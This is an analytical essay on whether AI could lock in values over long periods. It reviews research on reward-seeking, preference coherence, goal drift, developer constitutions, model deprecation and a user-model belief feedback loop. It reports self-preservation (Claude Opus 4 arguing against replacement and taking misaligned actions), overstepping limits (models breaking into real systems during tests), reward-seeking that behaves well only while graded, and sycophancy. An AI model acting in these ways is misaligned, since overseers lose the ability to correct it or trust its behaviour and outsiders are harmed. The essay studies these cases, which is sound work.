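The late model had broken its promise at nearly the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so its honesty seems to have depended on believing that a grader was rewarding it. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report. They could not tell whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

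*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a replication attempt that did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project, so it is limited evidence about other models, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking. It remains unclear which features of training make reward-seeking more likely.

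Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for that question. It describes how training pressures make some traits more common and predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model can score well either with a trick that suits one kind of task or by working out what the grader rewards, which helps with every kind. If developers replace one kind of task with a hundred kinds but keep the total number of attempts fixed, they reinforce each trick only about a hundredth as often, while working out what the grader rewards still helps on every attempt.

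A separate toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Even if an AI system rarely reasons about reward at the start, enough variety in its training can make such reasoning dominant. The rarer the reasoning is at first, the more variety this takes.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related account of how traits spread, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If z is the strength of a trait in an attempt and w is the weight that training gives the attempt, the average strength of the trait changes by

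$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

where the left-hand term comes from selection and the right-hand term from changes in the trait itself as it is passed on. Suppose half of a model's attempts show a certain habit, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.9 while the others earn 0.6. If each attempt's weight equals its reward and the habit passes on unchanged, the selection term is 0.075/0.75 = 0.1, so the habit rises from 50% of attempts to 60%. It does not have to cause the higher reward, because it can spread by merely accompanying whatever does.

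In one of the paper's experiments, a model learned to solve school mathematics problems while the experimenters tracked patterns in its internal activity. Patterns associated with higher reward at the start tended to become stronger, and those associated with lower reward tended to become weaker, but the initial association did not determine how much a pattern changed. The experimenters did not need to know what the patterns meant, so the experiment provides evidence about how traits spread but little about reward-seeking in particular.

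If the prediction about variety holds up, a faithful AI judge will be harder to build. Designers usually correct a wrong goal by training on a wider range of situations, including some where that goal leads to bad behaviour. Someone who wanted an AI to understand a constitution would probably train it on thousands of varied cases and reward good rulings. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores well in every case. The judge might rule as the founders wished while they were grading it, then behave unpredictably once they had died and nobody was grading its rulings, and error correction would preserve this flaw.

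### Whether models have coherent preferences at all

Asking whether a model keeps its values assumes that it has some. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), looked for them by asking models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios and checking whether one consistent utility function could explain the choices. A model that prefers A to B and B to C, for example, should also prefer A to C. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They found that more capable models made more coherent choices, and concluded that models develop value systems that nobody explicitly programmed.

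Critics reply that rewording such questions can change a model's answers. If a model prefers A to B in 90% of its answers to one wording and 30% of its answers to another, the average of 60% might fit a utility function well but predict neither set of answers. This objection is strongest against using a few survey questions to discover what a model would do with real power. It is weaker against the trend that Mazeika and colleagues report, because random answers would not become more coherent as models improved. However, better models might just be better at giving consistent answers.

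The trading experiments measured both what agents did and what they said. When Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end of a run to state their goal, the ones that had drifted most also tended to name the wrong goal most often. Wording mattered there too, since a more forceful prompt reduced drift. But that prompt also made the instruction clearer, so the result is not an example of an irrelevant change in wording altering a preference.

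A model with coherent preferences might not keep them. Fine-tuning might replace one consistent set of preferences with another, and the model would score high on coherence both before and after. Incoherence in today's models also would not rule out a lasting institution, because an AI official could reliably apply a rule without ranking every possible outcome.

### What tests lasting hours or days can show about centuries

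Short tests are good for finding ways an AI system can fail to keep its goal and for comparing remedies. For example, they have shown that the record left by a model that drifted from its goal can mislead the model that replaces it, and that a clearer prompt can help. But they are poor evidence that such failures will be rare enough over a very long time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, completed 240 runs without buying too few of the right stocks. Even if the runs were independent and perfectly representative, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1.2% per run. An agent with a 1% failure rate that did the equivalent of one run a day would fail three or four times a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure. An institution could do this by running many copies of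 the agent at once, which no human institution has been able to do with its officials.

More copies would not make each test longer, however. Testing a million agents for one day each would not show whether small changes build up in a single agent over decades, or how it would respond to a technology invented after the tests. Another problem is that a reward-seeking model may behave well in every test because someone is grading it.

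Arike and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were too simple for the best models even in 2025, when agents were already producing millions of tokens on some tasks. A low drift score therefore doesn't prove lasting stability. Their trading agents also faced unusually persistent pressure to change course, so an agent that drifted in the tests might drift less in ordinary work.

Instability in today's models is also weak evidence against the claim in *AGI and Lock-in*, which concerns what an institution could achieve if it had great resources and made stability a priority. Companies instead build today's models to be cheap, useful and easy for customers to instruct and fine-tune. An institution that prioritized stability could forbid fine-tuning, restart its agents before their records grew long, and check each agent's decisions against those of a fresh copy. Emergent misalignment shows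 that careless retraining can alter a model's values, but not that those values will change without retraining.

This defence should not excuse every failure. Failures that persist when capable people work hard to remove them should count most against the claim. Reward-seeking may be one, since wider training might not eliminate it, but researchers have been able to measure it in this way only since 2026 and have had little time to try remedies. It is also more relevant to whether founders could give an AI the goals they wanted than to whether the AI could keep the goals it had. In a more direct test, one team would have ample resources to protect a model's goals while another team tried to change them, over the longest tasks the model could do.

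## What deployed AI systems show about lasting values

The conduct of companies that deploy AI has so far provided some evidence of whether they try to keep the same values in place. Laboratory tests can't show this, though they can show whether a model keeps its goals. Developers regularly replace their models and rewrite the documents that describe how a model should behave. If AI were already locking values in, those values should be surviving these changes.

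### Stored models and working models

The clearest attempt at preservation is *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers any model Anthropic uses significantly in-house from then on. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen no other AI company promise as much.

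A stored model has no influence while nobody runs it, and Anthropic does not keep running its old models for long. The company says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. An early version of its *Model Deprecations* page guaranteed access to Claude Opus 3 until March 2025, about a year after the model's release. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the retirement date as 5 January 2026, so the model was in service for about 22 months.

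Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them and records their preferences for future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial of this process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview procedure and for more help for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page. This is a small influence on how the company treats later models. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a much greater influence, in which officials must follow a stored judge's rulings.

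The promise also depends on the company's survival. Someone else could take over the archive, but nobody has promised to.

One purpose of the archive is to make models easier to replace, since Anthropic hopes they will resist less if replacement does not mean deletion. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means but took misaligned actions when the scenario left it no ethical ones. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that AI systems would guard their goals in this way, although a fictional scenario is weak evidence of what a model would do with real power.

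### How often developers rewrite the values

Claude's values come partly from a document that Anthropic calls its constitution. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic published the original in May 2023 and replaced it on 21 January 2026, partly because Claude struggled to apply the old instructions to situations they didn't cover. Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that the new version relies more on principles and less on rigid rules, but includes some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping anyone make bioweapons. Anthropic uses the document to generate training data and to rank a model's responses, so revising it can change what later models learn.

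The published versions are less than three years apart, but there may have been other, unpublished changes between them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (November 2025) noted that only the 2023 text was public, that nobody outside Anthropic knew which version its current models used, and that the company had made no public commitment to share updates.

Other developers also expect to keep revising how their models should behave. OpenAI describes its Model Spec, which sets out this intended behavior, as partly a target it can improve over time, and it updated the spec in October 2025. Safety policies can change even faster. Anthropic put three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. That policy governs how the company manages catastrophic risks, so the revisions are evidence about the company's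 habits more than about Claude's values.

Microsoft is at an earlier stage. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) describes a draft that took five to six months to write. It would require the company's AI never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027. Microsoft asked the public to comment on the draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, before finalizing it.

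A model that followed Microsoft's rule on correction could not be the permanent guardian that MacAskill describes, because it would let its controllers rewrite whatever it was guarding. If every later version kept the rule, obedience would itself be a lasting value, but other values could still change. The rule also does not determine who gives the orders, so a ruling group that never lost control of obedient AI could keep its own values in force for as long as it wanted.

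Developers have so far archived old models but routinely overwritten the instructions in use. They can revise a document without reversing its values. Anthropic wrote the 2023 constitution to prevent harmful or unhelpful answers, and the 2026 version still prioritizes safety and helpfulness. Those aims are general enough to stay the same through almost any change in the behavior they require. Whether the new constitution counts as drift or learning depends on whether Anthropic had wanted to preserve its original rules or the reasons behind them.

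### Whether the systems follow the documents

A model's behaviour can also change while its developer's specification stays the same. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more inclined to flatter and agree with users, contrary to the company's specification. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals. *SpecEval* (2025) uses this case to argue for outside audits and describes a method. One model writes prompts that test each statement in a developer's specification, another answers them, and a third judges whether the answers comply. In the main tests, the answering and judging models come from the same developer, so the judge may share the other model's misunderstandings.

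In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. It has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to staff and transcripts for an independent investigation.

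These models kept to their assigned task too firmly, rather than drifting from it, and harmed outsiders whom nobody had meant them to affect. An institution that selected AI officials for their persistence could likewise end up with officials who carried out an order long after the evidence showed that the people who gave it would have wanted them to stop. Because the models were given a false briefing, the incidents are weaker evidence about how they would behave when correctly informed, but a stored judge would also depend on briefings it couldn't check.

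Governments can sometimes overrule developers on which models people can use. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. Interrupting access doesn't change a model's values, but a government that can do this could presumably make access conditional on changes to the model. Anthropic's constitution therefore lasts only as long as both the company and the government accept it.

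### A feedback loop between users and models

A value could also become entrenched without any company or government intending it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn from users who have absorbed them. They hypothesise that this loop will eventually make a population converge on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

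They support this with a mathematical model in which one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. The people take noisy measurements of it and report their current estimates to the AI, which combines them and sends the result back to everyone. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

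$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this product is 1 or less, the estimates converge on the truth. If it is greater than 1, early evidence outweighs all later evidence, and the group becomes confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so old evidence counts 4 times as much after one trip and 64 times as much after three. In a group of 100, the product exceeds 1 whenever both weights are above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may give less weight to a summary of many opinions than to a conversation with a few friends, so a huge number of users would not necessarily raise the product above 1.

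"Wrong" here means only that the group never reaches exactly the right answer. In the example with 100 people, the final error would typically be less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement, because people's independent mistakes mostly cancel out. The result is more worrying if people begin with a shared prejudice, which does not cancel out, or if the question is about values and has no measurable answer.

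### The simulations

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. Each simulated person began with an opinion, taken from a Reddit debating forum, on one of four topics, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinions and broadcast a combined view. The simulated people then revised their opinions according to how much the experimenters had told them to trust the authority.

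Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with the two most extreme positions at the ends of the scale. On all four topics, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In a debate about whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had damaged her legacy by not retiring earlier, the agents began divided, with an average near 0.5, and most were close to 0.9 after 200 rounds. Some agents reversed their views, while others became more hedged. The convergence on extremes held across eight runs.

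The simulations show that the loop can produce convergence, but not that it would do so among people. Every participant was a copy of the same model, so the agents may have moved partly towards opinions the model already tended to express. They also received no new evidence, whereas people can check some claims for themselves. Qiu and colleagues want later simulations to include such evidence, because a belief that evidence can still change is not locked in.

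### Signs of the loop in real conversations

They looked for the loop among real users by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted more than 5 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree, and ranges from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. A score of 0.5 would mean that the two typically fell within the same cluster of about 2,300 concepts. The main tests covered only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

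If users and models reinforce one another's beliefs, users' messages should become less diverse over time. On the main measure, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever the website switched to a version that OpenAI had trained on newer human data. It did at all three switches they could test. Other measures of diversity gave fairly consistent results for two of the switches, but not for the third.

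They also followed the most active 1% of users and estimated how much each version update changed the diversity of a person's messages, after adjusting for time, language, conversation length and other differences. To put the estimates on a common scale, the table divides each one by the standard deviation of the variation those factors left unexplained. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if updates had no effect.

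| Measure of diversity | Change per update, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between concepts, all messages | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Distance between concepts, without repeated templates | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| Distance between value-laden concepts (main measure) | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Position of value-laden concepts in the tree | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Variety of value-laden topics | −0.11 | 0.04 |
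| Difference in value-laden topics between conversations | −0.11 | 0.03 |

A fall of 0.11 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. That is a small change, though it could add up over many updates if nothing reversed it. All six estimates are zero or negative, but only two are statistically significant by the usual standard, and the estimate for the main measure falls just short.

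Several other explanations are possible. People may have moved certain kinds of work from one model to the other, which could account for some of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues doubt that this would explain a lasting difference in moral and political topics. Some users may have left for rival chatbots, but rival companies did not time their releases to match these updates. People who found the models repetitive may have stopped using them, which is one reason to follow heavy users separately. A brief rush to try a new version is unlikely to explain the results for individuals, because that analysis tested for lasting changes.

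It is harder to rule out that people changed what they asked, without changing what they believed, because each new version answered some questions better or worse than the last. Diversity would then fall when new versions came out even if OpenAI had never trained a model on users' messages. The study measures the concepts in messages, which are only an indirect guide to opinions. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. They suggest randomised experiments, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. Such an experiment could show whether the answers change beliefs, and an AI company could go further by randomly varying whether a model learns from its users' latest messages.

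Even if the loop were confirmed, we would not know how long its effects last. WildChat covers about a year, and Qiu and colleagues treat falling diversity only as an early sign of lock-in, because a population can become more uniform and then diversify again. They also name forces that work against the loop, including fact-checking and new abilities that models gain from sources other than human opinion. A developer can also counteract the loop by rewriting its model's constitution, which changes the model's answers for all users at once.

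### Stickiness over years and lock-in over millennia

Some features of today's AI will probably outlast the models that introduced them. Customers get used to a model's character and want its replacement to be similar. Anthropic released its 2026 constitution under a licence that lets anyone copy it, so parts of the text could survive in other companies' models. Text written by AI systems can also shape later models. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports that Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, proposed flooding the internet with examples of AI acting on good values so that later models would learn from them.

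This kind of stickiness could last for years or decades without amounting to lock-in. Suppose developers replace their models every two years, and each new model retains 99% of the previous model's strength in some trait. After ten years the trait would have 95% of its original strength, so an observer might think it permanent. After a thousand years it would have less than 1%. To keep half its strength for a million years, the trait could lose no more than about one part in 700,000 at each replacement, unless somebody kept restoring it.

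Developers haven't been trying to make their models' values permanent, so the frequent revisions of the past few years don't show that AI could never preserve values. An organisation would be stronger evidence of lock-in if it compared every new model with a fixed original, rejected any whose values had changed, and could stop anyone else from changing the standard. Anthropic keeps the old weights needed for such a comparison, but it still rewrites the constitution when it thinks it can improve it.

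## Which past causes of social change AI could remove

No government or moral code has stayed the same for even a few thousand years, so sceptics reasonably expect that none ever will. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill replies that a long record of change doesn't show that change will continue. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

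We expect the ball to settle because we know friction slows it, so the comparison helps only if the causes of social change will also run out. Societies have changed because rulers died, children disagreed with their parents, inventions upset old ways of life, and rivals conquered one another. AI could weaken all of these causes, but the case is much stronger for some than for others.

### Death and succession

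When a ruler dies, the successor may want something different. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. In extracts from a book chapter on Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. For Caplan, the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

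MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had the technology to copy his mind into a computer or to train an AGI to imitate his personality closely. Stalin could then live indefinitely and give every post in the Politburo, the police and the army to a copy of himself. MacAskill thinks this regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

Living longer might not have been enough to keep Stalin in power. Caplan has put the chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80% if his research programme to make himself immortal had worked. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagreed in a 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He had used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how factors such as age affect the risk of losing power at any given time. He estimated that without ageing,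 the average authoritarian leader would rule for only four more years, on top of about twelve, because most dictators lose power to members of their own circle before age becomes a problem.

But the average includes many dictators who, unlike Stalin, fall soon after taking power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, studied rulers more like him, using data on 181 authoritarian leaders in office between 1992 and 2019. Among "personalist" leaders, who concentrate power in their own hands instead of sharing it with a party or junta, those who were at least 65 and had governed for at least 20 years ended up ruling for 36 years on average, and half of those who left office did so by dying.

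These figures allow a rough test of Caplan's guess. Suppose such a ruler can expect 16 more years after 20 years in power, and natural death accounts for half his risk of losing power each year. Ending natural death would double his expected remaining time to 32 years and give him about a 13% chance of lasting another 65 years, roughly the time between Stalin's death and Sandberg's interview. For Caplan's 80% to be right, Stalin would have to have been far safer than other old dictators. That is possible because he had purged his opponents so thoroughly, but it is a large assumption.

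Sandberg's estimate concerns how long individuals stay in power, so it doesn't refute Caplan's broader claim, which is about what their regimes do. Regimes usually survive a leader's death. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of the 79 cases where a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2012. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), an interviewee put the figure for personalist dictatorships at about 80%.

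By this measure, though, the Soviet Union after Stalin counts only as a regime that survived. Torigian (2023) acknowledges in *A Hard Act to Follow* that the successions after Stalin and Mao brought more reform-minded leaders to power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an authoritarian leader leaves, especially if the leader was a personalist who had ruled for decades. So a dictator's death rarely ends the regime, but it may often change what the regime does, and someone who wants values to last must prevent that kind of change.

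Ending ageing would not stop a dictator's subordinates from overthrowing him, and it might encourage them, because they could no longer expect to inherit power by waiting for him to die. The copies in MacAskill's example are therefore more important than the immortality, since they replace the people most likely to stage a coup. But copies of Stalin might be a poor choice, because if he wanted power for himself, each copy might want it for itself. A ruler would be safer with AI officials who wanted to obey him, which requires alignment.

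The four-year average could also come from a few extreme cases. If 98% of dictators gained nothing from immortality and 2% gained 200 years each, the average gain would still be four years. Data on mortal rulers can't show what share of rulers would gain that much, and these exceptions matter more than the average for the distant future.

### Designing the next generation

Values also change because children don't simply adopt their parents' views. MacAskill expects AI systems to make up the vast majority of future beings, and the people who make these systems will be able to choose the systems' preferences. Parents may eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. He thinks a dictatorship with this power might not need surveillance, since it could create citizens who were certain to support it.

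Values could also stop changing without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die, rather than because they change their minds. If moral progress works the same way, people could unintentionally end it by passing on their own morality to every new mind. If parents in 1800 could have chosen their children's opinions, they might well have passed on their own views on slavery.

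Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris that some scientific revolutions do seem to depend on a new generation, as Planck argued, but that in others the scientists already in the field change their minds. If people often change their minds, choosing the values they start with will not be enough to determine the values they end up with. Designed AI systems might also change as they learn.

Even if every child shared its parents' values exactly, a society's overall mix of values would change if some groups grew faster than others. Suppose two groups begin with equal numbers, and one grows by 1% a year and the other by 2%. After 500 years, the second will make up more than 99% of the population. To prevent this, the society would also have to control how many new minds each group could create, which might be especially difficult if anyone could copy an AI system in minutes.

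### People who fix their own beliefs

People who live for a very long time might still change their minds, but MacAskill suggests they could use technology to prevent this. A digital person could edit the code or neural weights that hold a belief, and a biological person might eventually be able to make similar changes to their brain. A religious zealot could become permanently certain of a doctrine, or a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Ordinary people might also face social pressure to make themselves incapable of accepting views their community finds abhorrent.

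A change to a person's desires is most likely to last if the person also wants to keep the new desires. Someone who only wants to obey a religious teacher might later agree to have that desire removed, but someone who also wants to keep it would probably refuse. Even then, their behaviour could change completely if the teacher changed.

MacAskill worries about self-modification mainly where the people who do it will hold power for an extremely long time. But fixed beliefs might make it harder to keep power. A general who can't believe that the enemy has better weapons will plan badly for war. Rulers could avoid this by fixing only their moral views and leaving their factual beliefs open, if they could separate the two. Fixed beliefs would also threaten their power less if they had no serious rivals.

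The same technology could make values much less stable until people chose to make them permanent. Someone might try out several religions in a month, or a government might change its citizens' loyalties overnight. MacAskill notes that people's first choices about modifying themselves could strongly affect their final values, even if they never directly made any belief permanent. But this counts as persistent path-dependence only if somebody could predict whether the results would be better or worse, which would be hard for a long series of choices. His examples show that self-modification could preserve values, but there is no evidence yet on how people would use it.

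### New technology

*AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes two ways inventions change values. They can give some values an advantage over others. Agriculture, for instance, brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, which probably made people more willing to accept inequality. Inventions can also change how ideas spread, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism grow.

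Both would end at technological maturity, when essentially every major technology has been invented. MacAskill thinks AGI could produce many of the remaining inventions in years or decades. Even if maturity takes longer, he expects inventions to become rarer as fewer possibilities remain. Better technology would also help rulers forecast events, avoid mistakes, and manage floods and epidemics that might once have removed them from power.

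Nobody knows how many major inventions remain, and a slowdown in invention might not be enough to end the social change it causes. Suppose the first century after AGI brings ten inventions that each upset society. If every later century brings half as many as the one before, only about ten more will follow, however long civilisation lasts. But if the second century brings a half of the first century's total, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, about 88 more will follow over a million years. A historian would see progress slowing in both cases, and might struggle to tell which pattern it was.

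Finnveden and colleagues argue that values could stabilise before technological maturity if one coalition were already dominant. An invention might favour a weaker group's values, but it would be very unlikely to let that group overpower a coalition with an enormous lead and as many loyal AI systems as it wanted. They also expect aligned AI systems to be less constrained by their values than humans are, so a coalition could adopt a useful technology without adopting the values that once went with it.

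This reply works well for agriculture, where one way of life grew faster and defeated others. It works less well for the printing press, since a new way of communicating can spread ideas that persuade members of the dominant coalition itself. Technological maturity wouldn't completely solve this problem, because people could still think of new arguments or found new religions.

### Rivals and defence-dominance

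Rivals can force a society to change against its will. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their native allies conquered it. Rivals can also force change without invading. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

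A single world power would have no such rivals, but whether one will form is a political question. MacAskill's alternative is defence-dominance, in which holding territory is much easier than taking it. If this lasted, even fairly weak states could keep their territory, and conquest would no longer change borders. Castles and trenches once gave defenders this kind of advantage, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. A permanent advantage would have to survive every later invention, so MacAskill's argument requires defence to be dominant both before and at technological maturity.

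A state that nobody can invade can still change its values, through a revolution or because its people envy their neighbours' way of life. Defence-dominance would therefore do more to preserve who controls each territory than how they use it.

### The first allocation of the stars

MacAskill thinks settling space might permanently favour defence over attack, if star systems are very hard to capture. The first division of the stars could then affect who held power for as long as civilisation lasted. Letting settlers keep whatever they reached first would most benefit the groups that were strongest when settlement began, while auctioning the stars would favour the richest. Owners might later trade or give away some of their stars, but the original division would still influence the outcome.

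MacAskill says this could happen soon after an explosion in AI capabilities, because launching the spacecraft would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. The figures come from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates what it would take to send self-copying machines to every galaxy that a spacecraft could reach at a given speed. The spacecraft would need to slow down when they arrived, and the table compares several ways to do this. The last relies on the expansion of the universe, and would work best for very distant galaxies.

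| How the spacecraft slows down | Launch speed, as a share of the speed of light | Galaxies in reach | Launch time with 30-gram machines | Launch time with 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

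The claim about minutes or hours therefore depends on a machine that weighs 30 grams and can build an industrial base from an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that such a small machine is possible partly by comparing it to living things, since an acorn can weigh a gram and produce a tree. The 500-tonne machine comes from a much more conservative 1980 design. The launch times include only the time a finished swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would take to gather the energy, and leave out the time needed to build the swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that robots would make the collectors by taking Mercury apart. They estimate that this would take about 31 years, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels and using the new collectors to power further mining.

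Even the slowest launch would be quick compared with a journey of millions of years. But launching first would secure distant galaxies only if nobody could later build a much faster spacecraft. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a spacecraft travelling at half the speed of light would take 200 million years to reach a galaxy 100 million light years away. A rival's spacecraft travelling at 99% of the speed of light would take 101 million years, so it could launch 98 million years later and still arrive first.

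It is also unclear whether the first to arrive could keep what they found. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a spacecraft can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of dust weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit it that hard, so defenders might destroy attacking spacecraft by putting dust in their way. But a one-kilogram projectile at that speed would carry the energy of about 130 million tonnes of TNT, more than twice that of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. A target ten light years away would see the launch only about five weeks before the projectile arrived. We can't tell from energy and distance alone whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage.

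If defenders did have it, the settlers could still become very different from one another. An 80,000 Hours interview on colonising space raises the possibility that humans will one day be too dispersed to coordinate. Changing all of civilisation at once would then be hard for anyone, but the founders would also struggle to stop a distant colony from changing.

### If one cause remains

Removing most causes of change might have little effect if one remained. If a regime faces five independent threats, each with a 0.2% chance of ending it in any year, removing four of them would only extend its average life from about 100 years to 500.

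But the causes of change often depend on one another, so removing one can weaken another. In Caplan's account of totalitarian states, for example, a state with rivals has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world or fall dangerously behind, but what they learn may make them doubt the system. A state with no rivals could keep them ignorant, and a state whose leaders never died would have less need to train successors.

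For this reason, Finnveden and colleagues think that the world's values might stabilise without any institution designed to preserve them. They suggest this could result from a combination of technological maturity, human immortality, cheap and reliable alignment, and AI systems that are equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals. The last condition would mostly prevent some values from outcompeting others. They describe the combination as "not very unlikely", but it requires several uncertain developments to happen together. It also leaves out persuasion, which might still change the minds of immortal people after technology had matured.

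An early influence might last even if some change continues. For example, if the stars stayed with the descendants of their first owners, the first allocation could still matter after every owner's culture had changed many times. But someone who wanted to improve the future would need to predict which owners' descendants were likely to use the stars better, and that would be harder the more their cultures changed.

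### New causes of change

AI would also create new causes of change. MacAskill mentions weapons that many more people could make, including bioweapons, and highly persuasive new ideologies. Persuasion may be especially hard to eliminate, because a society that wants to correct its mistakes has to let people hear arguments that might change their minds. A ruler could use AI to censor dangerous ideas, but the censors would have to examine them and might be persuaded.

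Control over designed minds would also make some changes much faster. A new ruler has to persuade or replace thousands of human officials, which can take years. Someone who gained control of the system that updates AI officials might change all their loyalties in a day. So although replacing people with AI would remove many small sources of disagreement, it could leave the regime exposed to a single large failure.

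The existing causes of change could also act faster, since Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up wars and shifts in power. If a century's worth of events happened every year, an institution that would have lasted 500 years at today's pace would last only five. To survive for a million years at that speed, it would have to withstand as many events as would happen in 100 million years at today's pace. A society could avoid this by slowing down once it was secure, but it would first have to get through the fast period, when new weapons and ideologies were arriving and its safeguards were unfinished.

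## Political analysis of who could enforce a lasting order

Anyone trying to fix a society's rules in place during such rapid change would meet resistance, and rulers have never been able to overcome resistance alone. They need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to produce what the state taxes, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow gave up within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

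*AGI and Lock-in* describes how AI could end this dependence. AI systems would first take over every job that the regime needed done, from commanding the army to producing energy. People could then no longer do the regime serious harm by stopping work, only by attacking it, and more AI systems would watch for attacks. Finnveden and colleagues apply this to a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic power and acts to keep that power. They assume that the institution can make as many reliably loyal AI systems as it wants, so the argument fails if AI systems can't be reliably aligned.

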